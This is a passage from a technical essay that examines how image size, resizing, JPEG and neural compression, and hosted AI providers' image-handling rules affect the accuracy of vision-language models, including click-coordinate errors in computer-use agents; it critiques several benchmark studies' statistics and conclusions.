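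| Model | Total movement (points) | Net gain | Back-and-forth movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 29.9 | 23.7 | 6.2 |
| Kimi-VL | 22.6 | 20.4 | 2.2 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20.1 | 17.5 | 2.6 |
| InternVL2.5 | 17.0 | 15.3 | 1.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 15.9 | 11.8 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 15.7 | 14.4 | 1.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 10.9 | 7.1 | 3.8 |

Qwen2.5-VL still comes last, but the movements are small enough that chance could produce them with 1,200 questions. Li and colleagues also conclude that models that process images at their own resolution (Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL) are more accurate but less robust than models that cut images into tiles (LLaVA-OneVision, InternVL2.5 and MiniCPM-o-2.6). The table doesn't support a clear division, and the claim rests mainly on Qwen2.5-VL. Kimi-VL has less back-and-forth movement than LLaVA-OneVision, and its best accuracy,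 57.3%, is lower than MiniCPM-o-2.6's 58.5%.

These curves could still hide a lot of instability that cancels out in the averages, and the choice of sizes may hide more. All 12 sizes are multiples of 28 pixels, so the longer side of the image always fits Qwen2.5-VL's token grid exactly. The benchmark therefore never tests the rounding thresholds on that side, where *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* suggests problems are likely.

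The clearest case of instability in *Res-Bench* comes from mPLUG-Owl3, the model with the smallest total movement. On questions about image style, its accuracy was 39% at 112 pixels, 9% at 224 and 36% at 1,344. The test seems to have 100 such questions, so a fall of 30 points is far too large to be chance. Lost detail can't explain the fall, because the 224-pixel image contains more detail than the 112-pixel one. On questions about the location of objects, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 52% at 336 pixels to 38% at 448, then recovered to 48% at 560. This is weaker evidence of instability, because the category appears to have only 42 questions and the fall amounts to six answers.

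A model can also fail at low resolution when the image still contains the information, but in a form that particular model can't use. *VAREX* (2026) tested models on US government forms rendered at 200 dots per inch and again at 50. At 50 dots per inch, a line of 10-point type is about 7 pixels tall. Gemini models lost 1.7 to 3.5 points of accuracy, while GPT-4o lost 29. Open models with 8 to 17 billion parameters lost 38 to 40 points, falling from above 93% to the mid-50s.

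If the Gemini models could still extract nearly all the fields, most of the information must have survived the reduction, so the other models' losses were avoidable in principle. Model size doesn't explain these losses, because InternVL3.5-2B lost only 4.7 points. *VAREX* suggests that this model's vision encoder depends less on fine detail. Another possibility is that InternVL's tiling enlarges small images, so that each letter covers more patches.

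Testers can use this to estimate how much of a loss is unavoidable. If any person or model can answer from the reduced image, it still contains the information needed. Failure by every available model doesn't prove that the information is gone, because all of them might be weak.

Modest reductions in image size often do little harm to average accuracy. *MM-OptBench* (2026), which asks models to formulate optimisation problems from images and text, tested three models on 780 problems at five scales. It reran the full-size images alongside the reduced ones so that an old baseline wouldn't distort the comparison. Average accuracy was 16.1% at full size, 16.8% at 80% of the width and height, 15.6% at 60%, 11.0% at 40% and 2.4% at 20%. The models did poorly even with full-size images, and the averages don't show how many individual answers changed at 80%.

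Some newer hosted models seem less sensitive to lower resolution. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), GPT-4.1's accuracy stayed almost constant as researchers shrank the images, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision were more affected. The paper suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 on images of many sizes, but this is a guess because the company hasn't published the training data. The test used images that contradict common sense, and the *Res-Bench* results give good reason to expect accuracy to fall more steeply on small print.

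### Attempts at a remedy

Li and colleagues tried to repair small images before giving them to the model, whose baseline scores match those of Qwen2.5-VL. Small images show less detail and produce fewer visual tokens, so they first added blank padding, which adds tokens but no information. For images 224 pixels long, the best amount of padding raised accuracy by 0.8 points, and too much lowered it by 1.1. For images 448 pixels long, the effect ranged from a gain of 2.1 points to a loss of 0.7.

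Their evidence that moderate padding helps may be weak. The best result among 14 comparisons was 2.1 points, and if 10% of scores flipped between the padded and unpadded images, the standard error on 1,200 questions would be about 0.9 points. The experiment does suggest that a shortage of tokens isn't the main reason for poor performance on small images, because adding blank tokens improved performance so little.

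Super-resolution, which uses another AI model to enlarge a picture and fill in plausible detail, worked better. Enlarging 224-pixel images to 448 pixels raised accuracy from 44.5% to 47.3%. Real 448-pixel images scored 53.2%, so enlargement recovered about a third of the gap. Going from 448 to 896 pixels recovered about two-fifths of the corresponding gap. The study doesn't compare super-resolution with ordinary bicubic enlargement, so some of the gain might come from spreading each object over more patches.

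The detail that super-resolution adds can be wrong. If a blurred digit could be a 3 or an 8, super-resolution may turn it into a sharp 8, and a model that might have reported the digit as illegible would then read it with confidence. Average accuracy can rise even as such errors become more common. If the operator still has the original, larger image, sending that instead avoids the problem.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, continuing its training on 7,536 new examples: 628 images from spatial-reasoning questions, each at all 12 sizes. Average accuracy on *Res-Bench* rose from 48.6% to 50.8%, and the relative fluctuation score (RCE) fell from 0.461 to 0.433. Li and colleagues call the strategy highly effective at improving robustness.

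Most of that improvement comes from the higher accuracy, because the total movement only fell from 22.4 to 22.0 points. If it had stayed at 22.4, RCE would still have dropped to 0.441. For reasoning about objects, the ability closest to the training examples, accuracy rose from 45% to 61% and RCE fell from 0.539 to 0.478. Multiplying each RCE by its accuracy gives the total movement, which increased from about 24 points to 29, so the lower RCE doesn't show that the model became more stable. A copy fine-tuned on the same images at a single size would have shown whether mixing sizes made any difference.

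Two papers from 2026 propose remedies that don't change the model's parameters. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) argues that longer prompts make answers more robust. In its worked example, one image is shifted four pixels to the right, and two models answer four short questions with and without a paragraph of polite filler. In seven of the eight comparisons, the probability of the right answer changed less with the filler. Across 78 changes to the same image, the longer prompts always gave the smaller spread. Adding filler is easy to try, but one photograph is weak evidence that it works.

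*Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) compares a model's internal values for original images with those for slightly altered copies that changed the answer, and identifies a few directions in which the values tend to differ. When the model later processes a new image, software weakens the values along those directions at selected steps of the answer. The aim is to recover the answer that the model gave to the original image, so the method could also restore a mistake. It targets changes in exposure, blur and compression. It requires access to the model's internals, which most hosted services don't provide.

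### Visible damage and lost accuracy

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) examined whether a preprocessing change is safe if the resulting image looks fine. It used 49 kinds of distortion, 42 of them at three levels of severity and the other seven, such as mirroring the image, at a single level, which makes 133 settings.

The main comparison covers nine open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The models answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, a test of general visual understanding, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. The pictures matter much more on MMBench, where removing them lowered accuracy by 47 points on average, compared with 12 on MMMU-Pro.

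The "upsample" setting caused the largest loss. At its highest level, which enlarges the image sixfold, MMBench accuracy fell by 26 to 34 points in every model. Saxena and colleagues attribute such losses to interpolation artefacts that disturb the patches, and call the models "spatially fragile".

The 34-point loss is hard to interpret because the paper gives only the enlargement factor and doesn't say whether the image is then cropped back to its original size. Such a crop after a sixfold enlargement would keep only 1/36 of the scene, so the loss would come mostly from missing content. Enlargement alone is an unlikely cause, because in the same paper, shrinking images to 15% of their width and height, which certainly destroys detail, lowered performance by only 5 to 10 points on average in each model family. The result therefore doesn't show that enlarging an image is more dangerous than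 shrinking it.

The other large losses come from distortions that ordinary preprocessing doesn't cause. Strong elastic distortion, which warps the picture as if it were printed on rubber, lowered MMBench accuracy by 23 to 29 points. Mild "glass blur", which imitates the view through frosted glass, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average.

Mild changes that resemble real preprocessing did much less harm. Shrinking an image to 75%, rotating it by 5° and adding a 10-pixel border were not among the five most harmful mild distortions on MMBench for any of the nine models. Depending on the model, 64% to 90% of mild distortions lowered the score by at most one point.

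Among the single-level changes, swapping the colour channels lowered the MMBench score by 3.2 points and didn't lower the MMMU-Pro score. The older ImageNet classifiers lost far more, but their task was different, so VLMs aren't necessarily more robust. A loss this small would make an accidental channel swap harder to notice. Mirroring images left to right lowered the MMBench score by 6.9 points, and flipping them top to bottom lowered it by 10.3. Some of those losses are to be expected, because mirroring reverses any writing and changes the right answer to questions like "Which hand is she raising?", while the benchmark keeps all the original answers.

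Saxena and colleagues conclude that how severe a distortion looks only weakly predicts how much accuracy is lost. Comparing different kinds of distortion supports this: mild glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, more than darkening a picture to a tenth of its brightness. The paper's figures for the darkening are inconsistent (1.6 points on average across the models in one place, 4 points for the Qwen models in another), but both are well below 8.1. However, "mild" and "severe" have no common scale across distortions, so there was little reason to expect a severe case of one to be worse than a mild case of another.

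Severity is a better guide to lost accuracy within a single kind of distortion. On MMBench, the average correlation between severity and lost accuracy was 0.71, where 1 would mean that every step up in severity increased the loss. A more severe version did less harm than a milder one in 30% of cases, compared with about 83% if the order were random.

On MMMU-Pro, the correlation was only 0.34, and 56% of cases broke the expected order. But models depend less on the image in this benchmark, and each question is worth 0.19 points, so one or two answers can reverse the order. Chance is unlikely to explain the exception for glass blur, where the Qwen models lost 7.0 points on MMBench at the mildest level and only 4.1 at the most severe. This may be because heavier blurring smooths over the displaced pixels that cause errors.

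The benchmark also records how many answers flip between right and wrong. Across all the mild distortions on MMBench, 1.8% of answers went from right to wrong and 1.1% from wrong to right, so average accuracy fell by only 0.7 points although 2.8% of answers flipped. At the highest severity, 6.3% became wrong and 1.8% became right. Small disturbances change answers in both directions, while damage that removes information mostly makes them wrong.

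Letting a model write out intermediate steps before it answers didn't help consistently. Saxena and colleagues tested this with "thinking" versions of two Qwen models. On MMBench, the 8-billion-parameter thinking version lost an average of 3.0 points across the 133 settings, while the ordinary version's published scores imply a loss of about 2.5. Both versions of the smaller model lost between 1.8 and 1.9 points.

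The ICML 2026 version of *VLM-RobustBench* extends the test to 15 models from five families, including the hosted model GPT-5.4-mini, and still describes visible severity as a weak predictor. GPT-5.4-mini is much newer than the hosted models that Rosenfeld and colleagues tested, but it is a small model. It was also tested on distortions rather than four-pixel shifts, which best distinguish instability from the effects of lost detail.

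## Experiments with image compression

Upload forms often re-save photographs as JPEGs. The quality setting can be high enough that the image looks unchanged or low enough that faint print disappears. Researchers have tested models across this whole range, and some of their conclusions seem to conflict because they tested different quality settings or measured different things.

### Model rankings at high quality

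Feng and colleagues tested nine VLMs on images at four JPEG quality settings, the default, 70, 80 and 90, and kept the prompts and questions the same. People can barely see differences in quality above 70.

One test was the relative-depth part of BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, where the model has to choose which of two marked points in a photograph is closer to the camera. The other was MME, which depends more on general knowledge. The models' ranking on BLINK changed considerably between settings, but only one pair of models swapped places on MME. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to the fine visual detail that depth questions require.

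The paper's advice to fix the JPEG quality, or ideally to use a lossless format, is easy to follow, but the rankings are weak evidence for the explanation. The BLINK scores in the paper's experiment on markers are all multiples of 1/85, so the test apparently had 85 questions, each worth about 1.2 points. Llama 4 Scout got 76 right and Gemma 3-4B got 45. The models ranked second to sixth got 66, 66, 65, 65 and 64. If compression made Gemini 2.5 Pro miss three more questions, it would fall from joint second to sixth.

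Compression could reorder that group even if it favoured no model. Under the mild distortions in VLM-RobustBench, 2.8% of answers flipped between right and wrong, which would mean two or three flips per model on 85 questions. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, the gap between two models would typically shift by about two questions (√(2 × 2.4) = 2.2), which is the gap between second and sixth place.

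Hosted models also vary from run to run. In the autism-screening study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy differed by up to 7 points across identical runs, which would be about six questions here. Its rank on BLINK could therefore have changed even with identical images.

In their introduction, Feng and colleagues call the effect of compression statistically significant. However, the paired bootstrap they describe there compares marker styles, such as blue and red markers, and they report only ranks in the section on compression. In another experiment, they drew 1,000 random sets of 100 questions from a larger pool without changing the compression. The order of the models changed greatly from set to set, which shows how unstable ranks are on a small test.

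The stable ranking on MME is hard to interpret for a similar reason. If two models' scores are far apart, many answers can flip without changing their order. Comparing how often answers change on the two tests would show whether compression affects depth questions more.

### Traces in the encoder's vectors

There is better evidence that vision encoders respond to compression that people can't see. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues examined 47 encoders in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025). They randomly assigned each training photograph one of six levels of JPEG compression, then trained a linear classifier to identify the level from the encoder's vector alone. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time, but the classifier's accuracy could exceed 80% on ImageNet photographs with encoders trained to match images to captions, such as CLIP and SigLIP.

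Accuracy could exceed 80% in identifying which of three levels of sharpening or resizing had been applied to an image, compared with 33% for guessing. The interpolation rule was the hardest to identify, but the best encoders still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing.

The vectors also contain information about the camera. Photographers tend to use particular equipment for particular subjects, so Ramos and colleagues masked the central 95% of each picture to hide the subject. The classifier still identified the camera's manufacturer from the remaining border more than 20% of the time with every caption-trained encoder, and more than 30% of the time with some. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be correct 11% of the time.

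Many VLMs use encoders of this kind (PaliGemma uses SigLIP, for example), so these traces reach the rest of the model. To see when the traces matter, Ramos and colleagues labelled each test photograph according to the most similar vectors in a labelled collection. When the whole collection had one compression level and the test photograph had another, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when all the compression levels matched.

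The effect was much larger when compression was linked to the category. Suppose the test photograph shows a terrier, and the cats in the collection have the same compression level as that photograph but the other terriers don't. The cats' vectors then become relatively more similar to the test photograph's. This lowered accuracy considerably for the most sensitive encoders. JPEG compression had the greatest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while the interpolation rule mostly made little difference.

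Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement is extreme, because it requires a different collection for each test photograph. A milder version could easily occur in practice. For example, a company might detect forged receipts by comparing them with past examples. If most of its genuine examples came from an office scanner and most of the forgeries came through a messaging app that compresses heavily, the encoder might represent a genuine receipt sent through the app as more similar to the forgeries.

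Their camera experiment involved less artificial processing. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and used each encoder's vectors to match each photograph with the other one of the same subject. One encoder's success rate fell from nearly perfect to below 85% when the wrong candidates came from the same kind of camera as the photograph being matched. These experiments tested encoders on their own, so they don't show how often a VLM's answer would change.

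A follow-up paper, *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), investigated where the sensitivity comes from. In large training collections, the subject of a photograph is often linked to how it was taken or processed. Photographs of football, for instance, tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. An encoder learning to recognise subjects can therefore use faint traces left by the camera or the compression.

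To test this explanation, the researchers recompressed ImageNet with 22 combinations of JPEG quality and colour resolution and varied how closely each combination was tied to a category. With no link, the JPEG setting could be predicted from the trained network's vectors with accuracy close to chance. As the link became stronger, the setting became easier to predict, and compression interfered more with the labels. Resizing and camera manufacturer also became easier to predict, although the experiment manipulated only JPEG settings. This is strong evidence that the link caused these changes, because the researchers changed it while keeping the photographs the same.

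Training a network on randomly blurred, recoloured and grey copies of its images greatly reduced this sensitivity. DINOv2's developers used the same changes, and it is among the least sensitive encoders. For encoders that were already trained, Stojnić and colleagues trained an extra layer that makes the JPEG setting harder to identify, which also reduced the effect of compression on labels. Someone who runs an open VLM could try adding such a layer, but would have to check that the language model still works with the altered vectors.

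### Average accuracy under visible damage

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier work as showing that VLMs are "fairly robust to many common corruptions", which seems to contradict these findings. They suggest this robustness reflects how common such corruptions are in training data. For their own experiment, they chose noise, blur and snow because these cause more trouble, so the results are only indirect evidence about JPEG compression.

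The four models, all now old, had to name objects in photographs from Pascal VOC, a standard collection. The corruptions lowered the average accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT's written answers by 6.8 points, LLaVA-1.5's by 2.8, and InstructBLIP's by 0.5. BLIP-2's rose by 0.2, but that isn't very reassuring, since the model was right only 38% of the time on clean images.

Chandhok and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the encoders' vectors, and the results help explain how compression can alter a vector without altering the answer. For LLaVA-1.5, the corruptions lowered the classifier's accuracy by 6.0 points, more than twice the loss in the written answers. The researchers suspect that the written answers only appear more robust, because the language model uses little of the information in the vectors. On dog breeds, a classifier using vectors from LLaVA-NeXT's encoder was right 90% of the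 time, but the model's own answers were right only 31% of the time. If the model already uses little of the detail that distinguishes two breeds, damage to that detail can't lower its score much.

A VLM also can't be relied on to report that an image is damaged. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) measured the smallest change to an image that various models could detect. Models including GPT-4o and the InternVL2.5 series struggled with basic comparisons and did much worse than people. A VLM can therefore fail to report damage that a person would notice immediately, even though an encoder's vectors can contain traces that no person would see.

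For JPEG itself, Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RECAP*, tested quality settings of 10, 30 and 70 on HallusionBench, which checks whether a model's answers are supported by the image. They used three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that differed in their final stage of training. At quality 10, where the damage is obvious, accuracy fell as follows:

| Training method | Original images | JPEG quality 10 | Loss (points) |
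|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.8% | 53.9% | 8.9 |
| VPPO | 64.2% | 54.6% | 9.6 |
| RECAP | 66.6% | 57.0% | 9.6 |

Kang and colleagues present their method, RECAP, as more robust to damaged images, but it scores highest at quality 10 only because it scored higher before compression. It lost as many points as VPPO and slightly more than GRPO. The paper's tables give exact scores only for quality 10, the harshest setting. The paper describes compression at quality 70 as nearly imperceptible, so the loss of 9 or 10 points at quality 10 is a poor guide to the loss from an ordinary upload form.

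Evidence that VLMs are sensitive to compression is compatible with evidence that they are robust to it. Saving images as high-quality JPEGs can change an encoder's vectors, making a few right answers wrong and a few wrong answers right, while average accuracy stays almost the same. Large objects also stay recognisable under compression that would erase a decimal point. VLMs can therefore reasonably be called fairly robust in their average accuracy at naming large objects, but this doesn't establish that individual answers are stable or that small print stays legible.

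### Reading text in compressed images

*Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of compression and VLMs, which includes text. The test covered nine open models and more than a million compressed images, made with 11 codecs (methods of encoding and decoding images) at four file sizes each.

The experiments covered JPEG, two codecs based on video standards, and two newer kinds of codec, learned and generative. Learned codecs use a neural network trained to reproduce the original pixels from a small file. Generative codecs store less information and use an image-generating model to fill in plausible detail. The experiments did not include WebP, a common format on websites, and the results for the other codecs may not apply to it.

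The table gives the average loss in percentage points, relative to uncompressed images, for two of the models. OCRBench tests reading on 1,000 images, and SEEDBench tests general visual understanding.

| Codec | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reading | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, general | InternVL3-8B, reading | InternVL3-8B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 33.5 | 18.0 | 32.0 | 10.1 |
| VTM (video standard) | 24.2 | 8.0 | 24.4 | 5.6 |
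| ELIC (learned) | 8.7 | 4.0 | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| RDEIC (generative) | 40.0 | 2.2 | 40.9 | 1.8 |
| StableCodec (generative) | 66.2 | 4.5 | 67.0 | 4.2 |

Every codec harmed reading more than general understanding, and the difference was greatest for generative codecs. StableCodec lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's general score by less than 5 points and its reading score by 66. A generative codec can replace a blurred word with sharp shapes that resemble letters, which hardly matters for recognising a street scene but makes a receipt useless. An operator who tested such a codec only on a general benchmark would probably approve it.

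The table is better for comparing tasks than for ranking codecs, because each figure averages over several file sizes, and generative codecs are designed for very small files. The compression was also often severe. Zhang and colleagues found that models struggled to understand images accurately below 0.1 bits per pixel. At that rate, our 3,024 by 4,032 receipt photograph would take up about 152 kilobytes (12.2 million pixels × 0.1/8), whereas a phone typically saves such a photograph at several megabytes. The 33.5-point loss therefore doesn't measure the effect of an ordinary JPEG save.

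Using a larger model isn't a dependable remedy, since among InternVL3 models with 1, 2 and 8 billion parameters, the larger ones did not consistently lose fewer points when images were compressed. Models that scored higher on clean images mostly scored higher on compressed images too, but a strong model can lose more points than a weak one and still have the higher score.

Zhang and colleagues divide the loss into two parts. One comes from information that compression has destroyed, and the other from information that remains in the image but that the model can't use because the image looks unfamiliar. They trained an adaptor, a small addition to the model, to reduce the second part. An adaptor can't restore a digit that compression has erased, but a single one improved performance by 10% to 30% across different codecs and file sizes, so some of the original loss was avoidable.

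Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures pixel error, was among the standard image-quality measures most closely related to the models' reading scores. Scores on several general tasks were most closely related to measures designed to reflect how similar or natural images look to people. An image can therefore score well for natural appearance while its text is wrong. Someone choosing a codec for receipts should give more weight to pixel error than to a pleasing appearance, and should also test how well the model reads the compressed receipts.

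### Colour resolution and the quality setting

The JPEG quality number controls how coarsely the encoder rounds. A separate setting, called chroma subsampling, controls whether the encoder also reduces colour resolution, so two programs can both save at "quality 95" but use different chroma subsampling.

*Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) tested whether images optimised to improve a model's performance still worked after JPEG compression, and measured the effects of chroma subsampling and the quality setting separately. With chroma subsampling at quality 95, three small models lost 4, 5 and 34 points of accuracy. Raising the quality to 100 did not prevent the loss. Without subsampling, no model's accuracy changed by more than 0.3 points at quality 95, and the largest loss at quality 75 was 2.1 points.

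These images are far more fragile than ordinary photographs because their effect depends on patterns that optimisation put into the pixels, so a receipt photograph wouldn't necessarily lose 34 points. But the result shows that an image can survive fairly coarse rounding and still be ruined by a setting that the quality number doesn't include.

The same setting may have affected the BLINK experiment. BLINK's default marker is a small red circle, and chroma subsampling blurs fine red shapes more than black ones. If Feng and colleagues saved their images at reduced colour resolution, compression could have made the markers harder to locate as well as affecting the photographs. Repeating the experiment with the same images saved at the same quality but full colour resolution would test this.

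### Saving an image repeatedly

A receipt photograph might be saved with lossy compression several times, by the phone, a messaging app, an upload form and perhaps the provider's own software. For JPEG, the number of saves matters less than whether the settings or the position of the image change between them.

In the earlier example, saving with a rounding step of 16 turns a coefficient of 9 into 16. A second save with the same step leaves it at 16, because 16/16 is exactly 1. The image then stops changing, apart from small errors from converting the coefficients into whole-number pixels and back. But if the second program uses a step of 10, 16/10 = 1.6 rounds to 2, and the coefficient becomes 20. This is more than twice its original value, even though the second step is finer than the first.

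Repeated saves also keep altering an image if it is cropped or resized between them, because the encoder's blocks then cover different pixels. A chain of apps that each resize the image can therefore damage it more than one program that saves it ten times without changing anything else.

Repeated compression with a learned codec can keep degrading an image even when the settings stay the same. *Your Codec, Your Generator* (2026) put 24 images through 50 rounds of compression. With the learned codec ELIC, average PSNR fell by 3.5 decibels between the first round and the last, so the squared pixel error grew to about 2.2 times its first-round level. With the generative codec MS-ILLM, average PSNR fell by 2.0 decibels at one setting and 4.7 at another. The paper's modified versions of both codecs reproduced the first compressed image exactly in every later round.

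A customer's photograph is unlikely to go through anywhere near fifty rounds of compression, and the experiment measured only image quality, not VLM performance. Because PSNR is related to reading scores, repeated compression with an unmodified learned codec would probably harm the reading of small text before the recognition of large objects. The number of saves needed to change a VLM's reading of a receipt would depend on the codec, the print size and the model.

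## What hosted model services do to images

Customers of hosted services such as OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's can't inspect the software that prepares their images. They can read the provider's published rules and test them by checking how many tokens the provider charges for an image and comparing answers under different settings.

Most of the published rules concern image size. Here we use a screenshot as the example instead of the receipt, because agents (programs that let a model operate a computer) send one after almost every click. Our screenshot is from a 4K display and measures 3840 × 2160 pixels.

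### One screenshot under three providers' rules

OpenAI lets developers set each image's detail level to low, high, original or auto, and uses auto if they don't choose one. According to OpenAI's October 2026 guide, the service never enlarges an image, but shrinks it if it exceeds the model's maximum width or height, keeping its proportions. It then counts the patches needed to cover the image, in the same way as Anthropic but with patches of 32 × 32 pixels. If the model has a patch budget at that detail level and the count exceeds it, the service shrinks the image again.

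On GPT-5.4, `auto` works like `high`, which allows up to 2,048 pixels on the longer side and 2,500 patches. The service shrinks our screenshot to 2048 × 1152, which needs 64 × 36 = 2,304 patches, within the limit. On GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, `auto` works like `original`, so the screenshot keeps its size and needs 120 × 68 = 8,160 patches.

The effect of the "low" setting also depends on the model. On GPT-6 Astra, it shrinks the screenshot to 512 × 288. On GPT-5.4, it allows up to 2,048 pixels per side and 6,144 patches, so the screenshot becomes 2048 × 1152, the same as on "high". A 2048 × 2048 image keeps its full size on "low" and needs 4,096 patches, while "high" shrinks it to 1600 × 1600 and 2,500 patches. On GPT-5.4, "low" can therefore cost more than "high".

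Anthropic has no detail setting, and the size limits depend on which of two tiers a Claude model belongs to. The standard tier allows 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1,568 visual tokens. The high-resolution tier, for Claude 4.7 and later models, allows 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens. According to Anthropic, our screenshot becomes 1456 × 819 on the standard tier and 2576 × 1449 on the high-resolution tier. The token limit determines the standard-tier size, because at 1568 × 882 the screenshot would meet the length limit but need 56 × 32 = 1,792 tokens.

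The token limit can shrink an image even when both sides are under the maximum length. In Anthropic's example, an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch measures 1075 × 1520 pixels but needs 2,145 tokens, so the standard tier reduces it to 924 × 1307.

Google's media resolution setting limits the number of tokens directly. Google's *Media resolution* page lists maximums of 280 tokens per image for low, 560 for medium, 1,120 for high and 2,240 for ultra high on Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models. The default is 1,120. Google recommends ultra high for operating a computer, so a developer who sends our screenshot with the default setting gets half the recommended maximum. The page doesn't give dimensions in pixels, so outsiders can't calculate the screenshot's new size.

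| Model and setting | Size after resizing | Patches or tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, auto, high or low | 2048 × 1152 | 2,304 |
| GPT-5.5, auto | 3840 × 2160 | 8,160 |
| GPT-6 Astra, auto | 3840 × 2160 | 8,160 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 2104 × 1184 | 2,442 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 512 × 288 | 144 |
| Claude, standard tier | 1456 × 819 | 1,560 |
| Claude, high-resolution tier | 2576 × 1449 | 4,784 |
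| Gemini 3 and 4, default | not published | up to 1,120 |

The last column is useful only for comparing settings from the same provider, because OpenAI's figures count patches before it applies a price multiplier, and its patches are larger than Claude's. The sizes are easier to compare across providers. A letter 20 pixels tall on the original screenshot is about 13 pixels tall on Claude's high-resolution tier, 11 on GPT-5.4, 8 on Claude's standard tier and under 3, too small to read, on GPT-6 Astra's low setting.

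### When only the model's name changes

Developers often upgrade by changing only the model's name in their code. If they go from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and leave the detail setting unchanged, the model receives 3.5 times as many pixels from our screenshot. OpenAI announced the new default when it released GPT-5.5 on 24 April 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Going from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 roughly triples the number of pixels. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) date that change to 16 April and describe it as automatic.

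This makes it hard to compare models fairly. If GPT-5.5 reads a small label that GPT-5.4 misread, the new model may be better at reading, or it may have received a larger label. A tester can distinguish these explanations by also running GPT-5.5 on high, which gives it the same 2048 × 1152 image as GPT-5.4. With Claude, the tester can shrink the screenshot to 1456 × 819 before sending it to both models.

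An upgrade can also cause the service to reject an image that it used to shrink. For example, GPT-5.5's default setting shrinks a surveyor's plan of 6000 × 6000 pixels to 3200 × 3200. GPT-5.6's default keeps the original dimensions, which come to 35,344 patches according to OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*. This exceeds the API's limit of 30,000, so the service rejects the plan unless the developer chooses the "high" setting, which reduces it to 2,500 patches.

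Advice written for one model may not suit the next. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* recommends the auto setting for most pages and the original setting for tiny or handwritten text, but the two do the same thing on GPT-5.5. Google's labels vary too. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* defines low as 64 tokens and medium as 256, less than half of what the same labels allow on Gemini 3 and 4.

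The model behind a fixed name can change. OpenAI regularly points the name "chat-latest" to a newer model, most recently on 7 October 2026, so a developer who uses it can get different image rules without editing anything.

### Clicking in the wrong place

When a model answers with a position, such as where to click on a button, the coordinates depend on the size of the image it received. Claude gives coordinates in the resized image, so the agent has to scale them back up, as in the earlier receipt example. Suppose a standard-tier Claude model places a button at (728, 410) in the 1456 × 819 image. On the 3840 × 2160 screen, the button is at 728 × 3840/1456 = 1920 across and 410 × 2160/819 = 1081 down, near the centre. If the agent doesn't convert the coordinates, it clicks 1,192 pixels too far left and 671 too high.

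A developer would probably notice an error that large. Converting with the wrong size is a subtler mistake:

| Size used in the conversion | Where the agent clicks | Error in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1456 × 819 (correct) | (1920, 1081) | 0 |
| 1456 × 840 (includes padding) | (1920, 1054) | 27 up |
| 1568 × 882 (ignores the token limit) | (1783, 1004) | 137 left, 77 up |
| 2576 × 1449 (wrong tier) | (1085, 611) | 835 left, 470 up |

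The padding mistake comes from the strip that Anthropic adds to the bottom edge of the image. The error grows from nothing at the top of the screen to 54 pixels at the bottom. A test that clicks only on a menu bar would pass, even though the agent would miss a small checkbox near the bottom of a form.

The wrong-tier mistake can appear after an upgrade, because code that was right for Opus 4.6 uses the wrong size for Opus 4.7. OpenAI's models have the same problem. Code written for GPT-5.4's default setting has to multiply coordinates by 3840/2048 = 1.875. GPT-5.5 receives the screenshot at full size, so the same code would move a correct click at (1920, 1080) to (3600, 2025).

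Some screens need another conversion. On a Mac, a screenshot often has twice as many pixels in each direction as the mouse's coordinate grid. If our screenshot came from such a display, the agent would have to halve (1920, 1081) to about (960, 541).

Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) calls the size mismatch between the screenshot and the shrunken image the model receives the primary cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. The company advises developers to shrink screenshots themselves, and claims that this improves accuracy more than almost any other change. It bases this claim on internal tests and gives no figures. The geometry supports the claim for agents that convert click coordinates between the two sizes incorrectly, but shrinking the screenshot first can't help much if the agent already converts them correctly, because the model gets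 an image of the same size either way.

Converting coordinates correctly doesn't restore lost detail. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on the 4K screen is about 6 pixels wide in the 1456-pixel image, and a one-pixel error in that image becomes 2.6 pixels on the screen. OpenAI's *Computer use* recommends original detail for screenshots to improve click accuracy, but again gives no figure.

Published code can go out of date. The code in Anthropic's May 2026 post calculates the largest acceptable screenshot for Opus 4.7 from a limit of 3.75 million pixels, while the current documentation counts visual tokens. For our screenshot, both methods give 2576 × 1449. For a screen of 3200 × 2400 pixels, the post's code gives 2236 × 1677, which needs 80 × 60 = 4,800 tokens, 16 over the current limit. The service would shrink the image again, to 2212 × 1659, and an agent that didn't correct for this would click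 up to 34 pixels too far left.

### Rejecting an image instead of shrinking it

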